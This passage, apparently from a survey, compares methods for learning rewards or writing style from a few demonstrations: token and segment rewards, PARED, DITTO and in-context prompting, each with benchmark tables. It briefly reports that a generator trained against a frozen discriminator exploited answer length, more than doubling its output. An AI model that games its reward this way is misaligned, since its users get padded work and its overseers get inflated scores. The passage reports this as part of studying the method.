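| Text | First model (1st letter, 2nd letter) | Second model (1st letter, 2nd letter) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ba | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| bb | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 |

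Both models give the ranking a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.17 if all three texts had the same total. But only the first model gives an opening "b" a lower reward than an opening "a". This matters because Yang and colleagues update each token using its own reward, without adding the rewards of later tokens. With the second model, the generator would learn nothing about the first letter. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the data don't guarantee that the totals are divided sensibly among the tokens.

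In their few-shot task, the generator writes prompts for a classifier, RoBERTa-large, and a task metric ranks the prompts. For each labelled example, the metric measures how far the probability of the right label exceeds that of the most likely wrong one. The 16 examples per class therefore serve as a verifier of how well each prompt works.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | News topics (AG News) |
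|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the classifier | 80.6% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 85.9% | 89.6% | 74.9% |
| RLPrompt | 90.5% | 94.2% | 79.7% |
| Token rewards, average | 92.6% | 94.7% | 82.8% |

The lead over RLPrompt is modest, given standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 points on SST-2. All the prompts have the same length, so the sum and the average are equivalent. The soft maximum did slightly better on two datasets and slightly worse on the third, but these differences were within the normal variation between prompts.

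The five best prompts listed for film reviews all contain "rated" and end in "Grade". One of them, "guys filmmaker filmmaker rated Grade", reached 94.2% accuracy. A discriminator trained on human-written instructions would probably have rejected it as machine-generated.

To test whether the gains came from token rewards, Yang and colleagues instead learned one reward per text from the same rankings. On the prompt task, the results became less stable and no longer clearly beat earlier methods. In their summarisation task, the learned rewards only set each token's weight in likelihood training. Token rewards accounted for most of the gain on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the average ROUGE score was 31.3 for the best earlier method, 31.7 with one reward per text and 32.6 with token rewards.

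The advantage over RLPrompt grew with prompt length, from 2.1 points at five tokens to 10.2 at ten and 15.7 at twenty. But accuracy fell for both methods, to 80.9% with token rewards and 65.2% for RLPrompt at twenty tokens, and the longer prompts mostly repeated words such as "Movie". Neither method had its settings tuned for longer prompts. Token rewards seem to reduce the credit assignment problem without solving it.

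A token may be only a fragment of a word, which is hard to judge by itself. A follow-up paper, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025), therefore gives rewards to short segments. A new segment starts wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token, because tokens inside a phrase are usually easier to predict than its beginning. The reward model learns from comparisons of whole answers, and each answer's score is the average of its segment scores. During PPO, every token in a segment receives an equal share of the segment's reward.

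The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, against an older version of GPT-4.

| What receives a reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 31.3% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Each token | 27.2% | 23.2% | 26.0% |
| Each segment | 34.0% | 28.5% | 30.4% |

Segments did best for all three models, while token rewards were worse than a single reward for one of them. Yin and colleagues also found that the segment rewards had to be scaled according to their position in the answer. Without this scaling, the Phi-3-mini model's length-adjusted win rate on another test, AlpacaEval 2.0, fell from 31.1% to 19.6%. However, the reward model learned from a public collection of about 700,000 comparisons, so the method needs many judgments instead of many expert texts and isn't few-shot.

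### A discriminator with eight inputs

PARED, by Wiliński and colleagues, still learns from expert texts, but its discriminator receives only eight numbers for each answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic model of these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and a constant. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer came from an expert.

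A discriminator this small can't memorise an expert's wording. It could still overfit in the few-shot setting, because a model with this many weights can usually separate any 16 expert answers from any 16 generated ones. More generated answers would make this harder, as does PARED's penalty on large weights.

The main experiments used either 4,000 or 500 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so the results show how PARED learns from a stronger model rather than from people. The generator was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, and the table shows the trained model's win rate, excluding ties.

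| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With fewer demonstrations, fine-tuning's score fell by 21 points and that of PARED alone by less than 8, which moved PARED ahead of fine-tuning. This supports the idea that a simple discriminator needs fewer expert texts. But 500 demonstrations is still far more than 16 per class, and the results don't show whether PARED would work with so few.

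Much of PARED's success without fine-tuning may come from the model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness. When Wiliński and colleagues used the average of that model's two scores as the reward, with no discriminator, the win rate was 72.4%, about the same as for PARED with 4,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations made a clear difference only after fine-tuning, when the same reward reached 73.8% and PARED reached 85.8%.

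The choice of properties also mattered. With a frozen discriminator, the fine-tuned generator learned to exploit length, and its answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480. Refitting the discriminator during training kept the average near 648. Removing length from the list of properties raised the win rate of PARED alone from 72.1% to 84.6%, a larger gain than from using eight times as many demonstrations. So PARED needs someone who knows which properties matter and a reliable way to measure them. It can't teach anything outside the list, such as an author's sentence rhythm.

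### Many comparisons from each demonstration

There is no list of properties or metric for an individual's writing style. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method designed for this case that uses fewer than ten demonstrations.

1. The generator briefly trains on the demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning.
2. It writes several answers to each demonstration's prompt.
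3. DPO trains it on pairs of answers. In 70% of the pairs, a demonstration ranks above one of the latest answers. In 20%, a demonstration ranks above an answer from an earlier round, and in 10%, a newer generated answer ranks above an older one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a few rounds.

DITTO assumes the order of these pairs, as RankGAN and GAD do, so nobody has to judge them, but it trains no separate ranker. Shaikh and colleagues derive it from inverse reinforcement learning by expressing the reward through the generator's own probabilities, as DPO does. With seven demonstrations and ten answers to each prompt, one round yields 70 pairs of a demonstration and a new answer, though these pairs contain only seven expert texts.

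The DITTO experiments used seven training texts from each of 20 authors. Ten authors had written emails and essays, and ten had written news articles. The generator was an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared pairs of generated texts and picked the one closer to a text by the author. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others.

| Method | Emails and essays | News articles |
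|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, Mistral | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Examples in the prompt, GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO's leads are statistically significant except the one over GPT-4 on emails and essays. In another test, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails as demonstrations, then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, fine-tuning won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt won 51.6%. GPT-4 with instructions that the participants had written and refined won 46.9%.

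These results are strong evidence against the claim that inverse reinforcement learning is infeasible with a few examples. DITTO beat fine-tuning on the same seven texts without abundant demonstrations or rollouts from unfinished texts. But it needed a generator that could already follow instructions. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that a model can't learn both to follow instructions and to write in a particular style from a handful of demonstrations.

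The win rate on emails and essays fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the generator wrote all its answers at the start instead of producing fresh ones during training. It fell to 45.8% when the reference model in DPO was updated every round, as in SPIN, probably because of overfitting. Training for more than six rounds also made the results worse. Most of the benefit of extra demonstrations came from the second and third, and the fourth through seventh added little.

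To compare demonstrations with preferences, one of the researchers also wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of answers. DPO trained on these judgments did worse than DITTO, even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. When the pairs came from the original model, the judgments hardly helped, because none of the answers resembled what the researcher wanted. The data come from one person, but they suggest that ranking a generator's samples is a poor substitute for examples when a person has to do the ranking.

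DITTO takes about 15 minutes per author, compared with two minutes for fine-tuning. The resulting model can also lose general skills, and some models responded to requests for programs with refusals that included the phrase "no idea how to write code". Developers can avoid this by storing the changes as a removable add-on and switching it off for other tasks.

### The same examples in a prompt

Putting the examples in the prompt requires no training, but the model has to process them every time it generates text, and it may miss some of what they show. In Shaikh and colleagues' test, prompting performed much worse than DITTO on the same Mistral model. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, which suggested that a stronger model could close it.

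*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with newer models on the same two collections, again with seven training texts per author. It also tested an extended prompt called TICL. The model tries to write one of the author's texts, compares its attempt with the original and explains the differences in style. The failed attempt and the explanation then go into the prompt. This gives the model the same contrast that DITTO learns from, without changing its parameters. GPT-4o judged which text was closer in style to other texts by the author.

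| Win rate against DITTO | Emails and essays | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, examples only | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples only | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% |

Prompting with plain examples beats DITTO in three of the four comparisons. But DITTO was still used to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is weaker than the prompted model, so these figures don't show which method is better for the same model.

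*HyPerAlign* (2025) also used smaller models, but with help from a much larger one. A 70-billion-parameter model first describes an author's traits and style in words, and another model then writes according to that description. For one author of emails and essays, an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat DITTO in 92% of comparisons, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Results varied by author and model, and for another author Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters won only 37.5% of the time.

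The case for training is clearer in Yang and colleagues' classification task, where the learned prompts beat prompts containing examples on all three datasets. But the task used RoBERTa-large, which is small by current standards, and a modern model would probably learn more from the same examples. Wiliński and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a model with demonstrations in its prompt, so it is unclear whether PARED would beat one.

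For style, a learned reward may add little to what prompting achieves. Cho and colleagues also had the judge compare generated texts with what the author had written for the same prompt. For news articles, the judge chose DITTO's text over the author's 10% of the time, and text from Claude 3 Sonnet, given only seven examples in its prompt, 53.5% of the time.
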